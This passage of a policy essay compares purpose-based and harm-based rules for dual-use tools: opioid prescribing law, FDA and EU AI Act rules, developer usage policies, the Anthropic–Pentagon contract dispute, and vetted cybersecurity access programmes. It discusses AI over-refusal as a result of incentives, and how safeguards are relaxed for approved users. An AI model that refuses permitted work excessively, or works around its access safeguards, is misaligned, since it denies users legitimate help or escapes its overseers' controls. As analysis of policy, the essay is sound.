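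The rule does not list diagnoses, so a doctor can generally prescribe an opioid off-label and still comply. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, it combines a strict default with a broad permission. It also makes pharmacists a second check, with what FDA Law Blog's *Good Doc, Bad Doc* (2022) calls a "corresponding responsibility" to fill only prescriptions with a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist doesn't examine the patient but may notice that one doctor's patients all pay cash for the same combination of pills.

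In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court considered how the law should treat a doctor whose idea of a legitimate purpose differs from everyone else's. Juries had convicted two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn, of unlawfully distributing drugs, and Kahn had received a 25-year sentence. Both argued that they had believed their prescriptions were medically appropriate. According to Reason, the judge told Ruan's jury that a doctor acts lawfully when treating a patient "in good faith" and in line with generally accepted medical standards. Under that instruction, a jury could convict a doctor who sincerely held very unusual views about treatment.

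The justices chose between three tests:

- The government argued in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States* that a doctor must make an objectively "honest effort" to prescribe for legitimate purposes, so unreasonable personal views are no excuse.
- Justice Breyer's majority opinion held that once a doctor produces some evidence of authorisation, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised, or intended it to be.
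- Justice Alito would also have protected doctors who act in good faith, but would have left them to prove it.

All nine justices agreed that the convictions could not stand on the existing reasoning. SCOTUSblog explains that under Breyer's test, prosecutors can't convict even a doctor who prescribes far more than the norm if the jury thinks the doctor might have believed the prescriptions were helping. Whether the belief was reasonable still matters as evidence, because the more unreasonable it is, the less likely a jury is to think the doctor really held it.

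This test makes some guilty doctors harder to convict. But wrongful convictions affect patients as well as doctors. *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid "Ruan" in the Supreme Court* (Rothstein, Dyche and Irzyk, 2023) describes fear of prosecution as a major reason people with chronic pain struggle to get appropriate treatment. A doctor who prescribes to a dealer may go to prison, while one who turns away a patient in pain rarely faces any penalty. If a government punishes AI developers for every missed abuse but never for a wrongful refusal, it should expect them to refuse too many legitimate requests for the same reason.

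The high standard of proof applies only to criminal convictions. A state board can discipline a doctor for careless prescribing without showing what the doctor knew. An AI developer that suspends an account on suspicion is in a similar position to the board, except that a doctor is normally entitled to a hearing.

### When is software a medical device?

For devices, purpose determines whether the FDA has authority. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, quotes the statutory definition, which covers products "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Regulators infer this intention largely from the manufacturer's claims. A wristband that counts steps to encourage exercise is normally a wellness product, but it becomes a medical device if its maker sells it for detecting heart disease. EU law applies a comparable idea, "intended purpose", to AI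 systems.

Approving uses one by one works well for software with one job. For example, a program that looks for lung tumours on scans can be tested on scans from patients whose diagnoses are already known. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most authorised AI devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, including in its intended use.

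Whether software counts as a medical device also depends on who uses it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that recommends treatments falls outside the definition of a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for them. A program that gives a doctor a list of asthma treatments can therefore avoid regulation as a device. If it gives recommendations to the patient instead, it meets the definition, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some such products.

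The exemption also depends on whether the professional has time to think. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses ordinary patient records to estimate future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider. It does intend to regulate a version that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The guidance cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which gets worse when they are in a hurry.

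Generative AI fits this system poorly because it has so many possible uses and answers. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A few generative AI devices have "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* notes that the paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as a risk. Because nobody can test every possible question, the paper suggests assessing these devices partly as medicine assesses doctors, with exams, supervision and public reporting. It would grade risk by what the software does, from supplying information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong answer.

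A medical device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than the general-purpose model inside it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The model's developer could file information about it with the FDA, but filing would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A hospital product can have a stated use even if the model inside it has thousands, so evaluating the device avoids the difficulty of giving a general-purpose model a single purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal for purpose limitation faces the same difficulty.

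None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it proposes no change and does not settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

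### General chatbots

Millions of people ask general chatbots about their health, and the FDA does not currently regulate those chatbots as medical devices. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which can connect to medical records and help users understand test results. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reported that the company did not intend it to make formal diagnoses. ChatGPT Health's disclaimer describes it as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition", according to Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* (2026).

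The Petrie-Flom Center's article argues that the product nevertheless meets the definition of a device. This argument is a good one. Someone who uploads a worrying blood test and asks what is wrong wants something very close to a diagnosis, and a sentence in the terms of use won't change what they do with the answer. If a disclaimer were enough, a developer could avoid medical device rules by not listing the purpose that attracts many of its users.

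The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) takes the opposite view of chatbots that people use for mental health support. It argues that the chatbots' advice involves no clinical relationship or personalised diagnosis, and that companies are already improving safeguards, for example by training models to recognise distress. The first point is weaker for a product that reads a user's own medical records. But if every chatbot that answers health questions were regulated, developers might block such questions rather than seek approval, and people who can't afford a doctor would lose the most.

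A doctor who prescribes trazodone for insomnia is going beyond the manufacturer's label, much as someone who uses a chatbot for a diagnosis is going against its disclaimer. But the doctor can consider the patient's other drugs and notice if something goes wrong, while the chatbot user may have no professional involved.

### Users without a doctor

For most AI users, no professional who could lose a licence reviews a request before the model answers, whether a programmer wants an exploit or a stranger asks about viruses. A hospital can reasonably allow any use that a competent professional endorses, but that rule has no obvious equivalent for an anonymous account.

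Some AI users have someone who could approve their work, much as a doctor prescribes a drug. A university may have a biosafety committee, and a penetration testing company may have a manager who signs contracts with clients. An AI developer could rely on their approval for uses not on its permitted list, though this would exclude capable people who work alone. The approval would also be a weaker safeguard than a prescription unless the person giving it had a legal duty and something to lose.

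Medicine also differs from other dual-use work in who gets hurt. A patient can hear about the risks of an off-label drug and accept them, and usually bears most of the harm if it goes badly, while the victims of a cyberattack haven't agreed to any risk. Eguale and colleagues' findings are therefore a better guide to AI tools that give users bad medical advice than to tools that help users attack other people. Opioid prescribing is a closer comparison for tools that enable attacks, since its legality depends on the purpose of each prescription, even when the drug is approved for the diagnosis.

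Doctors also see their patients again. The Quebec researchers could link the reason for a prescription to its result because both were in the same record. An AI developer may keep a complete record of what a user asked and how the model replied, but it usually has no way to find out what happened next.

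## How do AI laws, contracts and usage policies combine the two?

The European Union's AI Act takes the idea of an intended purpose from product safety law, which also covers medical devices, and adds a list of bans. AI developers' usage policies also combine prohibitions and permissions. In 2026, a dispute over two prohibitions led to a court case between one developer and the US government.

### The EU AI Act

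Article 5 of the Act bans certain practices, such as building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. It also bans companies from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Annex III lists uses that are legal but "high-risk", in areas that include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The provider, the company that puts a system on the market, must manage its risks, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. Transparency rules apply to chatbots and AI-generated images, but the Act does not regulate most other uses.

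The Act therefore mainly prohibits harms, with a second list of uses it allows on conditions. A company that invents a new use for AI can usually go ahead. If the use proves risky, the European Commission can add it to Annex III by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must review the annex every year. A new ban under Article 5 needs a full legislative amendment, which takes longer.

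Legislators made such an amendment in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI omnibus, added two bans and postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
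| New bans on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, an employer can use AI to reject job applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, but data protection and discrimination law still apply.

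### Live facial recognition by police

The EU AI Act's ban on live facial recognition contains a short rule that permits it for certain purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only if a system identifies people at a distance, works in real time, covers a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement. The ban doesn't cover a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone verifies one person's identity and doesn't search a database. It also doesn't cover a shop that looks for known shoplifters on its own behalf, though that use counts as high-risk.

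Police may use live facial recognition for only three purposes:

- finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Suppose police believe that a kidnapper has taken a child to a railway station. Before they can search the station's live video for the child's face, several things have to happen:

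1. The country must have passed a law that allows this purpose. Each member state decides which of the three to adopt, so the same search may be legal in one country and illegal next door.
2. The police must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
3. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search, including its limits in time and place. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours.
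4. If the system finds a match, two trained people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it.

The police must also report each use to two regulators.

These checks work partly because the purpose leaves evidence. A missing-person report exists before the police ask to search, so the judge doesn't have to rely on the officers' word. Similarly, a lender has a loan application before it asks for a credit report. But the checks are slow and expensive, so they suit a few serious searches a year, and nobody could apply them to the millions of requests that people send to AI models every day.

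### The purpose of a general-purpose model

Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Regulators look for this purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. As under the GDPR, the regulated company states the purpose itself and is then bound by it.

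This works well for software that only ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose chatbot can rank applicants, write poems and plan holidays. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, a lawyer argues that a provider can fail to prevent a use without intending it. If that is right, most of the responsibility moves to the employer. Regulators could reply that a provider whose usage policy permits recruitment has accepted recruitment as one of the product's functions.

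The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are closer to the regulators' position. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system would then be high-risk. Prohibiting such uses in the terms of service would not prevent this classification if the company's examples or marketing promoted them. For example, a chatbot provider could not rely on a ban on recruitment uses if it also published a guide to sorting CVs with the chatbot.

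Under this approach, providers that state a vague purpose take on more duties, so they have a reason to be specific. It also deals with disclaimers better than American practice does, where OpenAI attaches a disclaimer about diagnosis to a product that reads users' medical records. But the guidelines would not be binding even in their final form. DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July.

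Suppose the provider does exclude recruitment, clearly and everywhere, but someone in a company's personnel department uses the chatbot to sort CVs anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The company might then be responsible for risk management and technical documentation for a model it didn't build, because of a use its managers didn't know about. One lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters calls this a "massive time bomb". The fine can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million.

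The company may also have to manage without the original provider's help. That provider must normally share documentation and technical access, a duty the omnibus sets out in more detail. But Article 25 has always exempted a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Forbidding high-risk uses therefore spares the provider this work too, even if its customers ignore the ban. The job applicants lose out, because the only company responsible for the system's safety may know very little about how it works.

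### Banning an outcome as well as a purpose

The omnibus's two new bans depend less on what a provider intends. One covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The other covers systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It is aimed at "nudifier" apps, which alter photographs to make clothed people appear naked, but general-purpose tools can do this too. In early January 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and xAI could truthfully say that Grok had many other purposes.

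Legislators dealt with this by writing one test for providers and another for users. A provider may not sell a system if making such images is its intended purpose, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use the system for the purpose of making the images. Someone who edits holiday photographs with a badly protected tool does not break the law, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited image by accident.

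The preamble to the European Union's regulation gives examples of suitable safeguards, including filtering training data, training models to refuse, and using classifiers. A provider must also respond when people report ways around its safeguards. "Reasonable and adequate" is a standard rather than a detailed rule, and what meets it will change as the technology improves.

This is a better way to handle general-purpose models than intended purpose alone. The provider is responsible for how easily the system produces the image, which it can control, and the user is responsible for wanting it. But the approach depends on recognising the harm in the output. It is fairly easy to recognise a nude image of a real person, but not whether that person consented. A similar ban would be much harder to apply to cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless outputs can be identical.

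The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply, about eleven months after the Grok images spread. That delay is A in the earlier formula for slow amendments, and it occurred in a case that had attention across Europe.

### Usage policies in 2024

Developers can change their own lists much faster. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) is the first broad comparison of these lists and covers 30 developers as of April 2024. Klyman read each policy line by line, recorded every distinct kind of use it prohibited, then checked every policy against the combined list.

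The combined list had 127 categories. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi contained 6. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to the severity of the harm.

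A policy with a longer list of prohibitions is not necessarily stricter. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, so even a developer that never mentioned weapons forbade its users to make illegal ones. These general clauses work like a broad standard, and what they prohibit changes whenever the law does.

Klyman measured how similar two policies were by the share of 127 categories on which they agreed. Amazon's cloud service offered models from several developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the others on less than 60% of the categories. Amazon would therefore have had to track at least 51 differences between Anthropic's policy and each of the others. The real differences were probably smaller, because Klyman counted two prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical.

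Published policies were also only part of the rules, because large customers could negotiate contracts with different terms. Developers rarely explained how they enforced any of these rules. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a line from its usage policy that prohibited "military and warfare" uses, reportedly to make partnerships with armed forces easier.

### Current policies

Some policies that used to prohibit whole subjects now prohibit particular harms. In 2024, Anthropic was one of nine developers that prohibited political content such as campaigning and lobbying. Its current policy, in force since November, instead prohibits deception and voter suppression. A candidate can now use Claude to draft an honest leaflet, but not to invent a quotation from an opponent.

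The policy's exceptions vary with the danger. The ban on finding and exploiting security flaws leaves room for research on systems that users own or have permission to test. The surveillance section allows journalism, consensual tracking, and fraud detection that customers have agreed to. The weapons section has no exceptions and forbids designing or testing a biological agent to make it more transmissible, whatever the reason, although Anthropic mentions a separate programme that adjusts safeguards for vetted life scientists. This pattern fits the calculation for the virus experiment, where even a very small chance of misuse outweighs the benefit.

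The policy also has a middle list, between the bans and the unrestricted uses, that resembles Annex III. It covers recommendations in eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment. Customers may use Claude for these if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the person affected knows that AI was involved. The review isn't required for some decisions that wholly favour that person, such as paying an insurance claim. Paying a claim by mistake costs the insurer money, which is less serious than leaving a sick person without treatment, as a wrongful refusal could.

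The table compares the policy with the AI Act.

| Use | EU AI Act | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Police search live video for a missing child | A ban, with an exception if national law and a judge or independent authority allow it | A ban, unless a government contract changes it |
| An employer ranks job applicants | High-risk, with conditions from December 2027 | Legitimate, with human review and disclosure |
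| A shop infers customers' emotions to sell them more | High-risk, with conditions from December 2027 | A ban |
| A programmer tests their own server for flaws | No specific rule | Expressly outside the ban |

Other developers write their lists differently. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services for national security or intelligence purposes without OpenAI's review and approval, which is in effect a small permitted-purpose rule inside a list of harms. Google's policy, revised in December 2024, lets the company make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This is flexible, but users can't know in advance whether Google will grant an exception.

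Governments have begun to build on these policies. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose them, though not to enforce them. China's 2023 rules go further and require providers of generative AI to act against illegal use, for example by warning users or suspending their accounts. Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address, including content that would subvert state power.

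### Licences for downloadable models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't suspend users' accounts, so it has to rely on a licence. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study published the weights of their main model while restricting its use. These developers prohibited more uses on average (24.5) than those that kept their weights private (20). Klyman's explanations include that standard licences come with a long list of prohibited uses, and that a developer loses little by prohibiting a use when it can't enforce the prohibition anyway.

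Suppose a developer releases a model under a licence that forbids surveillance. A software company downloads it, adapts it and passes it to a customer, who uses it to track political activists. Enforcement can fail at each step:

- The developer probably never finds out, because the model runs on the customer's own computers.
- Licences of this kind rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights at all.
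- The software company may have no duty to enforce the terms against its customer, and the developer may be unable to sue a customer it never dealt with.

Even if the developer won in court, the customer could keep a copy of the model.

These licences still influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose. A bank is unlikely to build a product that the model's licence forbids. Klyman also points out that most people don't want to make prohibited content. The terms therefore mainly restrain the users least likely to cause serious harm.

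Several leading developers have since dropped such restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits any use, and OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache licence for the open-weight models it published that August. Little protection was lost, because the safety of a downloadable model depends much more on what the developer removes before release than on the uses its licence forbids.

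The EU's new bans on sexual images also apply to open-weight models, with some allowance for how a developer distributes them. Because the amended Article 5 requires *technical* safety measures, forbidding such images in a licence would probably not be enough. Under the preamble, safeguards should also withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them that don't involve significant technical changes to the model.

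### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the United States has no comparable statute, so contracts often set the limits on military AI. Anthropic's ordinary policy forbids weapons development and battlefield management, but the company can agree to different terms with a government if it thinks the remaining safeguards are adequate.

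In July 2025, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic accepted a wide range of military work but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two exclusions.

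On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) cites section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code as the legal basis for the designation. That section concerns suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in March, calling the measures retaliation. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

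At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them the way it inspects hardware. If so, it has to trust the supplier. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising official views, and had no reason it could state for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

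Lin neither decided whether Anthropic's exclusions were wise nor ordered the Pentagon, which remained free to buy AI elsewhere, to accept them. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight the ruling. Anthropic's narrower challenge to a second designation, made under a different rule, was then still before the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, that court had refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case.

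### Who should write the list?

The military and Anthropic both wanted a rule based on prohibited uses rather than permitted purposes. Under "any lawful use", the military may do whatever the law doesn't prohibit. Anthropic accepted that default but wanted two more prohibitions. They therefore disagreed about who may add prohibitions and who decides what the prohibitions mean.

The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the head of an AI company. It also argues that commanders need to know their tools will work. If a supplier can interpret its own exclusions, an officer might have to ask the company whether shooting down a swarm of drones counts as a fully autonomous attack. Officials also said that the exclusion for mass surveillance of Americans was unnecessary because such surveillance was already illegal.

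Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Amodei also said that today's models make too many mistakes to choose targets alone, though he did not rule out autonomous weapons forever.

The reliability argument is the stronger reason for letting a developer set limits, since the company that trained a model knows most about how it fails. How far a government may watch its citizens, by contrast, is a political question, and Congress would be a better place to settle it. Until Congress does, though, a company that declines to sell a service is not overruling anybody, provided the buyer has other suppliers. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the government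 acted against Anthropic.

OpenAI's terms are a possible compromise. The extracts it published allow "all lawful purposes", but also refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the versions in force at signing would continue to apply to its systems, even if the government later relaxed them. After criticism, it added a clause in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Its limits on weapons are looser than Anthropic's. The contract forbids the model to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate" human judgement rather than a human decision before every attack. xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work.

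Any of these limits is hard to enforce on a classified network, where the developer may not be able to see what users are asking. To address this, OpenAI kept its model on cloud servers, ran its own safeguards and involved security-cleared employees. Without a similar arrangement, a developer has to rely on the Pentagon's account of how it uses the model, just as an export official usually relies on a foreign buyer's.

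## How do AI developers grant access for approved work?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run verified access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. In such programmes, the developer checks applicants before it relaxes any safeguards, and it can usually see what they ask for afterwards. It therefore knows far more about these users than about soldiers using its models on a classified network.

### Three layers

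Both companies sort requests into three layers. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's rules.

| Layer | Cybersecurity | Biology | Who gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden harms | Extortion, denial-of-service attacks | Making a biological agent more transmissible | Nobody |
| Dual-use work | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Vetted users doing approved kinds of work |
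| Everything else | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | Elementary biology, medical questions | Anyone |

The top and bottom layers together form a harm-based prohibition, and the middle layer is a permitted-purpose rule. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* called the top layer "prohibited use" and the middle layer "high risk dual use". Approval unlocked the middle layer but never the top one.

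Vetting can change whether it makes sense to help. In the earlier example of a serious security flaw, the threshold for refusal was about a 1% chance of misuse. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 people who want help with an exploit are criminals. The chance of misuse is then 2%, so the developer should refuse them all. Now suppose the developer vets them, and rejects one in five honest applicants and nine in ten criminals. It approves 784 honest people and 2 criminals, which lowers the chance of misuse to about 0.25%, below the threshold.

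Account theft can easily erase that gain. If criminals steal the accounts of 1% of the honest users, the chance of misuse rises to about 1.25%, and the developer would have done better to refuse everyone. This is why the programmes have so many rules about passwords and devices.

People without approval may still get some help with dual-use work. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Fable 5.1 passes requests for penetration testing and exploits to the company's less capable Opus models. But in July the Opus models had their own blocks on exploitation, so they could also refuse.

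The boundaries between layers also move. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code for anyone, which Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 tried to prevent, but it is still not allowed to write the exploits. Finding these flaws has therefore moved from the middle layer to the bottom one, while scanning finished programs without their source code has stayed in the middle.

### Anthropic's three tiers

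Since 6 October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers. Anthropic sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing, imitating attackers, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
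| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic's top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Running critical infrastructure doesn't in itself qualify an organisation for this tier, so most hospitals would need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. The GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground similarly requires that no less intrusive method would work as well.

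Anthropic strictly enforces its limits on the number of people with access. On its platform for programmers, every administrator counts towards the total, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it removes somebody. In the upper two tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application.

Some acts remain forbidden in every tier:

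- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

The last ban depends on purpose, but it applies only to people who admit to a bad one. The others cover acts or their results, so they apply whatever reason the user gives and can also hinder defenders. For example, companies sometimes hire testers to simulate a denial-of-service attack, and those testers would probably have to do that part of the job without Claude.

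### What applicants have to show

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations must also attest that they protect their accounts. At first, this means using multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) and replacing access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a login method that resists fake sign-in pages and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

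Red Team Access requires background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. The other evidence depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one must provide all of the following:

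- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a client reference, test report or statement of work from the past year, with confidential details removed

A company with its own testing team must prove it runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also show that the team is skilled and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

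Most of this evidence shows that an applicant is real, competent and careful. The confirmation about advance approval comes closest to showing the purpose of a particular test, but the company confirms this once, in general terms, and doesn't send Anthropic each authorisation. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself. A link to a public register speeds up a review, but a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

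### Working for clients

Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code and systems. Suppose a hospital wants an outside firm to test its network with Claude's help:

1. The firm applies for Red Team Access in its own name.
2. Once approved, it applies again to offer penetration testing as a "managed service". It explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and names the company officer who signs off.
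3. The firm's staff run the test. The hospital gets a finished report that they have reviewed, but never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output.

Under the second approval, clients can use the model only through a vetted person. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw answers, but not yet for products that let customers write their own instructions. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme.

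In its October rules, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it saw a greater risk that they would pass on or repurpose the capabilities. It also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. Export officials have the same concerns about diversion, and an honest firm with a good purpose could fail on either.

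### Watching approved users

Enrolled organisations must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. Those already exempt from this requirement for Anthropic's most advanced models can remain exempt for internal work. A newer system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible customers store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. By default, the customer's own staff would do any human review. This protects confidential details of a company's weaknesses but relies on the customer to investigate itself.

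Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep using the generally available models. Anthropic says its classifiers still block some work that an approved user's tier allows.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is mainly for defensive work, such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red covers advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red.

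As of 30 November 2026, OpenAI relaxed its models' refusals as follows:

| Model | Without approval | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Relaxed | Relaxed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red | Relaxed |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Standard | Relaxed |
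| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Relaxed |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Relaxed, with a separate approval |

The approval a user needs therefore depends on the model as well as the work. An analyst with Blue access can examine malware with fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but gets the standard safeguards for the same task on GPT-6.2 Sol. This makes sense if an impostor could do more harm with a stronger model. It also leaves independent researchers without relaxed safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's three tiers instead differ mainly in the work they allow. All of them include its most capable Claude Mythos models, with different safeguards.

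### Why approval alone changes nothing

When OpenAI approves an organisation, its employees at first notice no difference, because the relaxed safeguards are off by default. Suppose a bank wants its testing team to use GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface:

1. An administrator applies, and OpenAI approves the bank for Daybreak Red.
2. OpenAI separately approves the bank for GPT-6 Cyber and verifies its security arrangements.
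3. The bank's account owner turns on Daybreak Red for one internal project. It can't be the default project that other work might use.
4. The team sends requests with that project's key, from a network address on an approved list.
5. Each request names the model and selects Daybreak Red. Selecting Red on its own does not switch the request to GPT-6 Cyber.

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have to turn on a switch, and their requests get the standard refusals whenever it is off. OpenAI also tells customers never to enable Daybreak for traffic from their own customers. Without these steps, approving a bank's ten testers might also relax the safeguards for thousands of its other employees and for the chatbot on its website.

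The bank's administrators therefore decide who in the organisation gets access, a decision OpenAI is poorly placed to make. Anthropic gives its larger customers a similar responsibility. It advises them to treat each approval like any other privileged access and not to approve most staff.

### Approved uses and cyber abuse

Participants in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program sign terms that list both permitted purposes and prohibited harms. The version in use in August 2026 appears on OpenAI's Malay-language application page, *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*.

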